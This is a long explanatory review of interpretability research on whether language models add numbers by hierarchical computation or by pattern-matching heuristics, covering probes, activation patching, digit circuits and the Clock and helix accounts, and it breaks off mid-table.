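# Hierarchical and pattern-matching accounts of arithmetic in neural networks, and what they imply for trust

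## What the dispute is about and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Nobody programs such a model to add, yet many models answer questions like "47 + 85 =" correctly, and researchers disagree about how they do it. On the hierarchical account, the network computes intermediate results, such as a carry, and then builds the answer from them. On the pattern-matching account, the answer comes from many learned associations between features of the question and likely answers, without a general procedure. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) pose the question in nearly these terms in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* and side with pattern matching. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read those steps, but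 the network still has to produce each number in them, and the dispute is about how it does so.

Arithmetic is convenient for studying this because its answers are exact, so grading them takes no judgement. Researchers can also produce unlimited questions and change them one digit at a time. Several different methods can lead to the same answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could use a known algorithm, a novel one, or a vast store of memorised questions and answers. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2023) adds that the vocabulary is tiny and that a small change in the input can change every digit of the answer, as when 999 + 0 becomes 999 + 1. A network that merely blends the answers to similar questions will therefore do badly on new ones.

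### Three ways to add 47 and 85

The simplest way for a network to answer 47 + 85 is memorisation, which means it has stored the answer, 132. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a large network to store the answer to each.

Another way to add is to combine heuristics, simple rules that hold for some inputs. For 47 + 85, one rule uses the numbers' rough sizes, upper forties and middle eighties, to place the sum between 125 and 140. Another uses their last digits, 7 and 5, to determine that the sum ends in 2. Either rule alone leaves many candidates, but only 132 satisfies both. No rule needs another's result, and each just makes some answers more likely. Researchers call such an unordered collection a bag of heuristics.

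To add 47 and 85 by column addition, the method taught at school, you start with the units. Seven and five make 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then four, eight and the carried 1 make 13, so the answer is 132. The order matters because the tens column needs the carry from the units column.

Memorization is of little use for a larger sum such as 4,047 + 3,985 = 8,032, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and few of them will have appeared in a model's training data. The heuristic "ends in 2" still holds, but the rule about 125 to 140 doesn't apply and needs a replacement, such as "both numbers are near 4,000, so the result lies between 7,950 and 8,050". That leaves ten candidates ending in 2. A finer rule, that endings of 47 and 85 give an ending of 32, would identify the answer, but the network has that rule only if training happened to produce it. Without it,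 the network may well give a near miss such as 8,042. Column addition needs no new rules, because it repeats the same step four times, with three carries.

Column addition is an algorithm because the same procedure applies whatever the numbers are. It still relies on a hundred memorised one-digit sums, such as "7 and 5 give a final 2", so using memory does not distinguish it from the other methods. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates, borrow a distinction between computations that follow a formal procedure across all contents and content-specific ones, which depend on the particular things they handle, as when a model continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Memorised answers are entirely content-specific. Heuristics are in between, since each covers a family of sums but no single rule covers every sum.

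Researchers can seldom tell these methods apart by accuracy alone. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) tested Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and found it right on 100% of two-digit sums, 95.5% of four-digit sums and 95.3% of six-digit sums. These scores are far too high for a model that only recalls whole answers, but column addition done correctly would make no errors. A rich bag of heuristics might produce them, and so might a column method that sometimes drops a carry, which is why researchers look inside the network.

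### From tokens to an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer reads text as tokens, units that may be words, parts of words or numbers. For Llama 3 8B every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so "47 + 85 =" comes to four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 in this model). Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the information at a single position, and its units are called neurons. Both add their output to the vector already there:

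$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP adds. The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, "=", into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring token is the most likely next piece of text.

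So information about 47 and 85 has to reach the "=" sign before the model can produce 132. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) traced the route in GPT-J, an open model with six billion adjustable weights. Early layers process the numbers at their own positions, attention in the middle layers (roughly 11 to 18) carries the information to the last token, and MLPs around layer 20 add information about the result. Nikankin and colleagues, who go on to argue for the pattern-matching account, found much the same route in Llama 3 8B. Both sides therefore accept the route, but they disagree about what the late MLPs do with the numbers once they arrive.

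In Llama 3 8B, a number like 4,047 takes more than one token, so the model has to assemble it from pieces. It also writes the answer in pieces, starting from the left, although carries start from the right. To avoid these complications, Stolfo and colleagues mostly kept to numbers up to 300, and Nikankin and colleagues to numbers up to 1,000. Much of the evidence about mechanisms therefore comes from sums like 47 + 85, where all three methods could succeed, and rather little from sums like 4,047 + 3,985, where their results differ.

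### Four ways of looking inside

A **probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity from the model's internal state. Yan trained one for each layer on the vector at the last position and found that the probes detected carries with nearly perfect accuracy at about layer 19, and somewhat less well in later layers. This shows that the information can be read from the state, but not that the network uses it, as Yan concedes and as Millière and Buckner stress for probes in general. For example, the units column produces a carry exactly when the two last digits add up to ten or more, so a simple probe could detect a carry in a state that holds only those two digits by doing the addition itself.

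**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses a particular internal state to produce its answer. The researcher saves the state while the model processes one question, then runs the model on another question and substitutes the saved state for the one that would normally arise there. If the answer shifts towards that of the first question, the model uses that state. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) saved a state while Llama 3 8B processed a word problem about x − y, with letters in place of numbers, and inserted it into a problem whose answer was 5 + 3 = 8. The model's preferred answer changed to 2, which is 5 − 3. Since the saved state held no numbers, it must have carried the operation.

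Patching shows where something happens in a network and, with careful controls, what kind of information is involved. Stolfo and colleagues compared pairs of questions with different results to pairs with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching the late MLPs had a large effect when the results differed and a much smaller one when they matched, so these MLPs apparently carry information about the result and not just about the input numbers. Patching a whole MLP does not reveal how the MLPs arrive at the result.

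**Ablation** means setting a component to zero, or to its average value, and seeing what the model can no longer do. A large loss in performance is evidence that the component contributes, but some of the loss may arise because setting a component to zero can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. A small loss is harder to interpret, because other components may do the same job, as when many heuristics push towards the same answer.

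The fourth term, **circuit faithfulness**, is a score for an explanation as a whole. A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task. To score it, Nikankin and colleagues fix everything outside the circuit at its average over many arithmetic questions and measure how strongly the model still favours the right answer:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

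$NL$ is the score of the correct token divided by the highest score of any token. The formula compares the circuit $c$ with the full model $M$ and with a model in which every component is set to its average value ($\emptyset$). The circuits in Llama 3 8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations. High faithfulness indicates that a circuit contains the right components. It does not mean that the circuit answers 96% of questions correctly, let alone that anyone understands 96% of what it does. A circuit that propagates carries and a circuit made of heuristics could both score 0.96.

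### What "hierarchical" can mean

The word "hierarchical" brings a difficulty of its own, because authors apply it to at least three different things.

One kind of hierarchy is nesting. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' (2017)* studied networks on a small artificial language of fully bracketed sums, made from whole numbers between −10 and 10 with plus and minus signs. In an expression such as (5 − (2 + 3)), one can work out the inner bracket first and use its value in the outer one. This hierarchy is in the expression, and a sum like 47 + 85 has almost none. The calculation doesn't have to follow the nesting. One can keep a running total from left to right, flipping the sign inside the bracket, which gives 5 − 2 − 3 and the same answer.

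Hierarchy can also run across layers, with later layers using results from earlier ones. Yan has something like this in mind in describing a "hierarchical process that favors internal computation over rote memorization". The hierarchical account depends on this sense of hierarchy, and the carry is the obvious example. Sequence alone is not enough to show it, because one quantity may become readable at layer 14 and another at layer 25 without the later one depending on the earlier.

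Other work uses the idea for a split between choosing an operation and carrying it out, which Cheng and colleagues call "abstract-then-compute". In Llama 3 8B, they find that the operation appears at layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation happens at layer 18. This order may not be general. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs (2026)* reports that attention brings in the numbers in the middle layers and the operator in the middle to late ones. The kind of question may explain some of the difference, since in Cheng and colleagues' word problems the model has to infer the operation from verbs such as "buys" or "eats". This sort of hierarchy is compatible with pattern matching, because a bag of heuristics could do the adding once the network has chosen addition.

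The literature has no agreed definition of "hierarchical", and both sides use the word. Deng and colleagues, who deny that models learn algorithms, describe the shortcuts that models learn instead as "hierarchically-learned". *Comprehension Without Competence (2025)* attributes "brittle hierarchical pattern retrieval" to language models and contrasts it with principled computation. A paper can therefore find hierarchy in a network without finding evidence for the hierarchical account.

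An algorithm need not be hierarchical in any of these senses. For example, one can add 47 and 85 by laying a 47-centimetre rod end to end with an 85-centimetre rod and measuring the total length. This procedure works for all lengths but involves no brackets, carries or choice of operation. According to one proposal, language models add with a similar method, the Clock algorithm, which rotates numbers around circles. Showing that a network follows a general procedure is therefore a separate task from showing that it builds answers from intermediate results.

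### The inference from hierarchy to trust

The dispute matters outside the study of arithmetic because many people find a certain inference natural. If a network computes intermediate results and builds its answer from them, it follows a procedure that does not depend on the particular numbers. It should then generalise reliably, meaning that it answers correctly on inputs unlike those it learned from, and this would give people reason to trust answers they have not checked. Researchers voice parts of this inference in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay on models that write out their reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", and Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it. Neither mentions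 hierarchy, which is an extra premise. Any step of the inference could also fail. A network might compute its intermediate results by heuristics and pass the errors on, or it might generalise well without computing any. Mitchell herself offers the example of AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting protein structures, as a black box that seems to work even though nobody understands its statistical associations.

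## The hierarchical account and its evidence

On the hierarchical account, a network that answers (3 + 4) × 5 correctly first works out that 3 + 4 is 7 and then multiplies the 7 by 5. If this is right, a representation of 7 should appear inside the network before one of 35 does, and changing that representation should change the answer. If a researcher replaces the 7 with a 9 and changes nothing else, the network should answer 45.

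The case needs both predictions to hold, because a bag of heuristics could reach 35 without using a 7. The bracket adds an odd number to an even one, so its total is odd and five times that total ends in 5. The rough sizes of the numbers place the answer between 30 and 40. Such a network might still hold a 7 because "3 + 4" so often comes before a 7 in text, but changing the 7 would then not affect the answer. Failing to find a 7 would not show that a network lacks intermediate results, since it could multiply out the bracket and add 15 and 20, which are also intermediate results, though not ones the brackets suggest.

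### Running totals in small recurrent networks

Researchers were looking for intermediate results in neural networks before transformers became standard. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained three kinds of small network on their artificial language of bracketed sums. One of these, the TreeRNN, is given the bracket structure and combines two values and an operator at a time, working from the innermost bracket outwards. Six of the eight TreeRNNs learned to compare the values of two expressions with 98 to 99% accuracy, and the other two did no better than chance. Because the TreeRNN is hierarchical by construction, its success shows only that a network can learn the combining step.

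The other two kinds, simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), process an expression one symbol at a time and store all their information about it in a single vector, here of 15 numbers. Their input includes the brackets but no explanation of what brackets mean. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind on expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers and tested them on expressions with up to nine. Three of the simple recurrent networks learned nothing about structure, and it is unclear how much the rest learned. Most GRUs could handle lengths that were not in the training data, though their error grew slowly as expressions got longer. They did much worse when the brackets were nested on the right, as in (5 − (2 + (3 − 4))).

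A network could work through such an expression in two obvious ways. With the "recursive" strategy, it finishes each bracket separately and stores the outer result until the inner one is ready. With the "cumulative" strategy, it keeps a running total and otherwise stores only which signs apply. These strategies produce different intermediate values. Just after the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), for example, a recursive network should hold −1, the value of the inner bracket, while a cumulative one should hold 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

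This difference allowed the researchers to test the strategies with probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers. They trained one probe to predict the recursive values from the GRU's state after each symbol and another to predict the running totals. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals but only 0.52 with the recursive values. A third probe predicted from the state whether the network was in adding or subtracting mode, with at least 98% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

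So the GRU seems to have kept intermediate results, though not the ones the brackets suggest. In terms of the three meanings of "hierarchical", the expressions were nested but the computation ran from left to right. The evidence comes entirely from probes, as nobody changed a running total to see whether the answer changed too. The cumulative strategy also fit the results imperfectly. The probes for running totals did badly on right-branching expressions, which should be easy for that strategy, and the values they read changed gradually where the strategy predicts jumps.

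This result also might not carry over to language models. A GRU has to compress everything it has processed into one vector, and a running total is a compact way to do that. A transformer has less need for a running total because its last position can attend to every number in the question at once.

### Looking for the intermediate value in a language model

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, for values like the 7. They wrote 8,547 expressions, each with three numbers from 1 to 9 and two operators of different precedence, such as 2 + 3 × 3 or (2 + 3) × 3. They kept only the 4,401 expressions, about half, that the model answered correctly.

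The main tool was the logit lens, which converts the running vector after a given layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. This shows roughly what the model would have answered at that point. If the model follows the hierarchical account on 2 + 3 × 3, we might expect a 9 to appear before the final 11. The intermediate value was the top-scoring token at some layer in 2,799 of the 4,401 cases (63.6%). It first appeared between layers 16 and 27, always directly after an MLP.

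This is the best match so far to the prediction that a 7 appears before the 35, and it concerns hierarchy across layers, the kind the account needs. But the logit lens, like a probe, doesn't show whether the model used the 9 to compute 11. The researchers also excluded wrong answers, so the results don't show whether the 9 appears less often when the model fails, as one would expect if the answer depended on it.

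They also trained a linear probe, which could predict the intermediate value from very early layers onwards. That result is weaker than it looks, because the probe can do much of the arithmetic itself, for products as well as sums. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, but if two numbers range evenly over 1 to 9, a weighted sum of them accounts for 88% of the variance in their product.

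The study includes interventions, but they concern other things. Switching off attention in the first layer made the model wrong in 95.7% of cases. But a model that relied on a bag of heuristics would do just as badly if it could no longer combine information from different positions. A more interesting experiment targeted the order of operations. The correct answer to 3 + 4 × 5 is 23, but working from left to right gives 35. The researchers swapped individual entries between the vectors for "+" and "×", ranked the entries by how much each swap favoured the left-to-right answer, and then swapped the most influential ones together. In several examples the model switched to the left-to-right answer. Exchanging the two signs would give 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, so these entries seem to affect precedence separately from the identity of the sign. However, the researchers chose the entries because swapping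 them favoured the left-to-right answer, and they don't report a success rate.

The researchers in this study did not change the intermediate value itself. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) did so for other two-step questions, such as where the company that makes a product has its headquarters. It separated cases where the intermediate answer ranked first or second at some layer from cases where it never rose above fifth place, then inserted a state from a question with a different intermediate answer. The effects differed clearly between the two groups, although they were smaller for the questions about companies. Models therefore seem to go through an intermediate answer in some cases and straight to the final one in others. The same mixture might explain why Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues saw the intermediate value in only 63.6% of cases. But they might equally have seen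 values that the model never used, as happened with the unwritten totals in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026).

Several models do poorly at multi-step arithmetic unless they write down intermediate values. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann studied GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022. It answered 97% of additions correctly when all the numbers were below 100, and 79% when they ranged up to 520. When the researchers included a third number, as in 75 + 16 − 48, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Using the logit lens after each attention step, they found that in 62% of these questions, at most one of the three numbers was ever the top prediction at the final position. The model may therefore have failed before computing any intermediate result, because it didn't bring the inputs together.

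In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), the same team tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B on sums of up to eleven three-digit numbers and found that they also fail when adding several numbers. These models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so larger ones may do better. Still, if a network could compute a subtotal and use it in the next addition, adding a third number should not be so hard. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that when models write their subtotals down, however, changing those subtotals does tend to change the final answer.

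When adding two numbers, GPT-NeoX-20B did build up the answer gradually. On the larger additions, the logit lens gave a number of roughly the right size at layer 28, while the correct answer emerged only around layers 35 to 40 and became clearly the top prediction in the last layer, 44. This order fits a hierarchy across layers, but accumulating heuristics would also produce a rough size before an exact answer. The authors also suggest that the model treats addition as a function that takes one number as its argument and transforms the other into the result, because usually only one of the two numbers became visible at the final position. The missing number could just as well be there in a form that the logit lens does not show, so their suggestion is a conjecture and not yet evidence of a procedure.

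### Choosing the operation before calculating

Better evidence supports a division of labour between choosing an operation and carrying it out. Cheng and colleagues began by testing the two skills separately. One example asks how much Weng earned if she makes $12 an hour and worked for 50 minutes. To test calculation alone, they asked models for the value of 12 × (50/60). To test formulation alone, they gave models the story and asked for that expression without its value, or replaced the numbers with letters and asked for x × (y/60).

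They gave such questions to several Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The problems came from GSM8K, which has school word problems that take two to eight steps, and from SVAMP, which has one-step problems, some with irrelevant details. When models had to answer GSM8K problems without a chain of thought, they made fewer mistakes in formulating the problems than in calculating the answers. When letters replaced the numbers, Llama 3 8B produced a correct expression for 45.7% of the problems and the largest Qwen model for 76.8%. Letting four of the models use a chain of thought raised their accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points in calculation, but only 6.7 points in formulation with letters.

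Cheng and colleagues conclude that a weak score on word problems need not mean weak reasoning, because a model may set up the right calculation and then get it wrong. They suggest the same explanation for the drop in scores when researchers alter familiar problems. The figures support this for models that answer directly, though at 45.7% these models also often fail to set up the right calculation. The result supports the hierarchical account less than it first seems to, because most of the calculations in GSM8K have several steps, so the models are weakest where they would have to pass one intermediate result on to the next. When Cheng and colleagues looked inside the models, they used only problems of one or two steps, because models so often fail at longer ones without a chain of thought.

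A model could have both skills without using them one after the other, so the researchers used activation patching. They saved Llama 3 8B's states as it processed a story about 5 + 3, then inserted them, one layer at a time, into its processing of a story about 11 − 7. If the choice of operation reaches the final position before the numbers do, an early swap should carry over the addition but leave the 11 and the 7 in place, making 18 more likely. Swaps at layers 13 and 14 had this effect. From layer 15 the saved state also contained the 5 and the 3, so 18 became less likely and 8 more likely, and by layer 18 the model's answer was 8.

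The number 18 is the answer to neither story, so the model cannot have copied it from the saved state. Its later layers must have combined the inserted operation with the numbers already there. The experiment that turned 5 + 3 into 5 − 3 is even stronger evidence of this, because the inserted state came from a story without numbers. That swap worked about as well between unrelated stories as between matched ones, and multiplication and division could be transferred too. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (2026) describes a similar order, in which the model first forms a plan of operations, and attention then moves the numbers to the answer position at around layer 40, where they join the plan.

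This intervention evidence is the strongest in any of these studies, but it supports only a hierarchy in which the model first chooses an operation and then executes it. The choice of addition is an intermediate result of a kind, since the model computes it and then uses it, but the model could still be using heuristics to add.

The logit lens results for GPT-NeoX-20B seem to contradict this order, because the plus sign became clearly visible only at layer 37, long after the numbers. But Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann also took the output of a single attention layer from a question with a minus sign and inserted it into the same question with a plus sign. Doing this at layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%, so the model was evidently using information about the operator more than 20 layers before the logit lens displayed it. The two studies therefore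 disagree less about the order than their readings suggest, and a computation may happen well before it becomes readable.

Expressions with two operators also require choosing which operation to do first. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked five models to complete sentences like "The first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5 is" and to calculate such expressions. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.8% of the questions about order and 96.0% of the calculations right. For each task, the researchers then extracted a circuit from the 2.5% of connections between components that mattered most, and tested whether the circuit for one task could perform the other.

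The circuits for calculating with numerals and with number words overlapped considerably, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that the chosen operation does not depend on how the problem is written. But the circuit for calculating could not fully perform the task of naming the first term, and the circuit for naming it could not fully perform the calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models have no fixed step for working out the order of operations, and that they may compute several terms at once, perhaps from memory or with heuristics. If so, this would count against the idea that models handle longer expressions by first choosing an operation and then executing it. The evidence for their suspicion is indirect, because a model might follow the order of operations whenever it calculates and still use other components to say which term comes first.

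### Digits worked out separately

A sum such as 347 + 231 can be split into smaller problems, one for each digit of the answer. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that language models solve these problems separately. This is surprising in Llama 3, because it represents 347 and the answer, 578, as single tokens, with nothing to mark their digits.

To find the circuit for each digit position, the researchers ran 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions without carries. For every MLP neuron in the relevant layers, they measured how well its activity distinguished the different one-digit problems at each position, for example 7 + 1 from 3 + 2 in the units. Neurons that did this well for the units made up the units circuit, and likewise for the tens and hundreds. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of these circuits.

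The test was again a swap. While the model processed 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activity of the units circuit in layers 15 to 24 with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, which has the hundreds and tens of one answer and the units of the other. Over 200 pairs of additions, such swaps produced exactly the intended mixture at these rates:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
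|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Many swaps failed, especially in the largest model, but an arbitrary disturbance would almost never produce the intended number. For the hundreds digit in Llama 3 8B, the average probability of the intended mixture rose from 0.23% to 45.79%. The addition and subtraction circuits also shared only 9% to 20% of their most sensitive neurons, depending on the digit. This is consistent with the operation being determined before these neurons act, as in Cheng and colleagues' results.

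Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, gave different results. At the point where the model writes the first digit of the answer, the researchers found a large hundreds circuit, a smaller tens circuit that faded after a few layers, and no units circuit. They suggest that the model also processes the next digit in case there is a carry.

The digit circuits come closest to the hierarchy across layers, of the three kinds, because the model seems to work out parts of the answer and then combine them. But it works out the parts in parallel, and no digit depends on another as it would in column addition. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested whether the units circuit passes on a carry. They took its activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and inserted it while the model was computing 347 + 231 = 578. The answer would change to 582 if the circuit passed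 on the carry, or to 572 if it controlled only the units digit. The shift towards 572 was much larger, so if Llama 3 8B computes carries, it apparently does so elsewhere.

Finding that place has proved difficult. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test based on column addition with an explicit carry. *MIB* searched a Llama model for a state that plays the role of the carry, so that swapping the state between two sums would have the same effect as swapping the carry. A state at the last position, in the middle layers, seemed to work at first, but the swaps failed completely on randomly chosen pairs of sums. Presumably the state held something that correlated with the carry in the first set of pairs but was not the carry itself. A successful patching result can therefore mislead if the pairs of questions are too similar. The carry is the textbook example of an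 intermediate result, but it still lacks the kind of evidence that supports the separate digits.

The digit circuits give some support to both accounts. When Baeumel and colleagues plotted the activity of the most sensitive neurons, they found many that seemed to implement heuristics. One neuron in the hundreds circuit responded to results from 900 to 999, and one in the units circuit responded to even results. They propose that such heuristics are parts of digit circuits, so that what looks like an unordered collection is organised by digit. They base this on inspecting 20 neurons per circuit in each layer and call it preliminary. If they are right, a model can split a sum by digit and solve each part with neurons that follow simple rules.

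## Addition as a rotation of numbers on circles

Column addition works for every pair of numbers, and so does turning a dial. If a meeting starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours, the hour hand moves three twelfths of a turn past the 10 and stops at 1. This uses no digits or carries, and the same movement works for every starting time. According to the best-developed claim that a language model adds by one general procedure, the model does something like this on several dials at once.

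### The Clock algorithm in small networks

An hour hand that moves forward 3 hours from 10 points to 1. This is addition modulo 12, which gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For a long stretch it only memorised those pairs, but it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

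A network has no dial, but it can store a position on a circle as two numbers, the cosine and sine of an angle. If the number $a$ has the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a fixed step, then adding $a$ and $b$ means finding the angle $w(a+b)$. Two trigonometric identities do this by multiplication:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

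The network then gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. Each step around the circle is an angle $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so 113 steps make $k$ full turns.

A perfectly precise network would need only one circle, but on a single circle some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too large lies only 1/113 of a turn from the correct one and scores 0.998. With $k = 35$, the same wrong answer is nearly half a turn away and scores −0.99. The network used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores, so a low score on one circle offsets a wrong answer's high score on another.

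Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the network's weights and activations. For $k = 14$, for example, the MLP produced $44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$, whose coefficients are nearly equal, as the identity requires. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. If the network had still depended on memorised answers, removing everything else should have raised the loss. Few explanations of a neural network are this complete, though this network is tiny, has only one task and gives each of its 113 numbers its own token.

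Networks that place numbers on circles can use different procedures to add them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the Clock algorithm and compared it with another, the Pizza algorithm. They trained networks whose attention could not depend on the input, which removed the networks' easiest way of multiplying. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but then averaged the two points and determined which slice of the circle the average fell in, as if the circle were a pizza. The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their average falls at the centre, where all the slices meet. The networks' scores depended on the distance between the two numbers, which is expected under the Pizza algorithm but not the Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that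 a single abstract algorithm covers both.

Researchers can also miss a procedure by looking for it in the wrong form. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seem disorganised when researchers look for the circles used in addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) rearranges the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and finds a Clock in these networks too.

### From circles to a helix

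Language models' representations of numbers contain circles, even though the models learn mostly from ordinary text and a sum like 47 + 85 has no modulus. The circles usually have periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal notation because last digits repeat every ten numbers. Researchers call these components Fourier features. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained an older model, GPT-2-XL, on sums of numbers up to 260. They found that components with long periods gave the rough size of the answer, while components with short periods gave exact remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even.

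A periodic pattern alone is weak evidence that a model computes with circles. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe did no better than chance at reading a number's last digit from the LSTM's representation. To show that a model computes with its circles, researchers have to alter them and test how the model's answers change.

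Such interventions are the core of *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). The study covers GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, which is an open model of similar size, and Llama3.1-8B. Given all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, these models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models represent a number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

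$B(a)$ contains nine quantities, the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods, and the matrix $C$ maps them into the residual stream. With only one circle, this would describe a helix, which goes round the circle as the linear part increases. The models' version has four circles and a single linear part shared by all of them.

On the circle of period 10, 47 is 4.7 turns and 85 is 8.5 turns. Only the fractions of a turn matter. Adding 0.7 and 0.5 gives 1.2 turns, which leaves 0.2, so the last digit of 47 + 85 is 2. On the circle of period 100, 0.47 and 0.85 of a turn add up to 1.32 turns, which leaves 0.32, so the last two digits are 32. Both 32 and 132 fit this result, and the linear part, which grows steadily with the number, distinguishes them. Although 7 and 5 add up to more than 10, no carry to the tens column is needed, because the circle of period 100 adds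 47 and 85 as whole numbers rather than digit by digit.

The large circle may seem to make the small ones redundant. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 36 degrees on the circle of period 10 and 180 degrees on the circle of period 2. Suppose a model scored answers in the same way as Nanda and colleagues' network and gave its circles equal weight. The scores for 47 + 85 would then be:

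| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 131 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 142 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The small circles easily rule out 131, but 142 scores nearly as well as the right answer. A slightly imprecise Clock should therefore often be wrong by exactly ten. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too small and 27.9% were ten too large. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model was dropping carries, but answers that were ten too small did not come significantly more often from sums whose last digits added up to more than ten. They take this to rule out faulty carrying, but one non-significant test is weak evidence for that conclusion.

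*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes a different helix, on which 0 and 9 lie far apart, to explain why most errors are off by one. Its evidence comes from probes and visualisations, and the paper does not locate the full circuit.

In principle, a model could add without circles by using only the linear part of its number representations, like laying rods end to end. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with GPT-J's representations. The numbers lay almost perfectly on a line, but adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. They suggest that models use circles because circles tolerate imprecision better.

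### Testing the helix in GPT-J

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark copied the model's state at the first number of one sum into a second sum that began with a different number. This raised the score of the first sum's answer. They then inserted an approximation of that state, built only from the helix's nine quantities. If the approximation left out something the model needed, the score should rise less.

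They compared the helix with two other approximations of the same size. One came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the states vary most, whatever those directions mean. The other was a polynomial in $a$, a smooth curve without built-in periods. These were the largest rises at any layer:

| Task | Actual state | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
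| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
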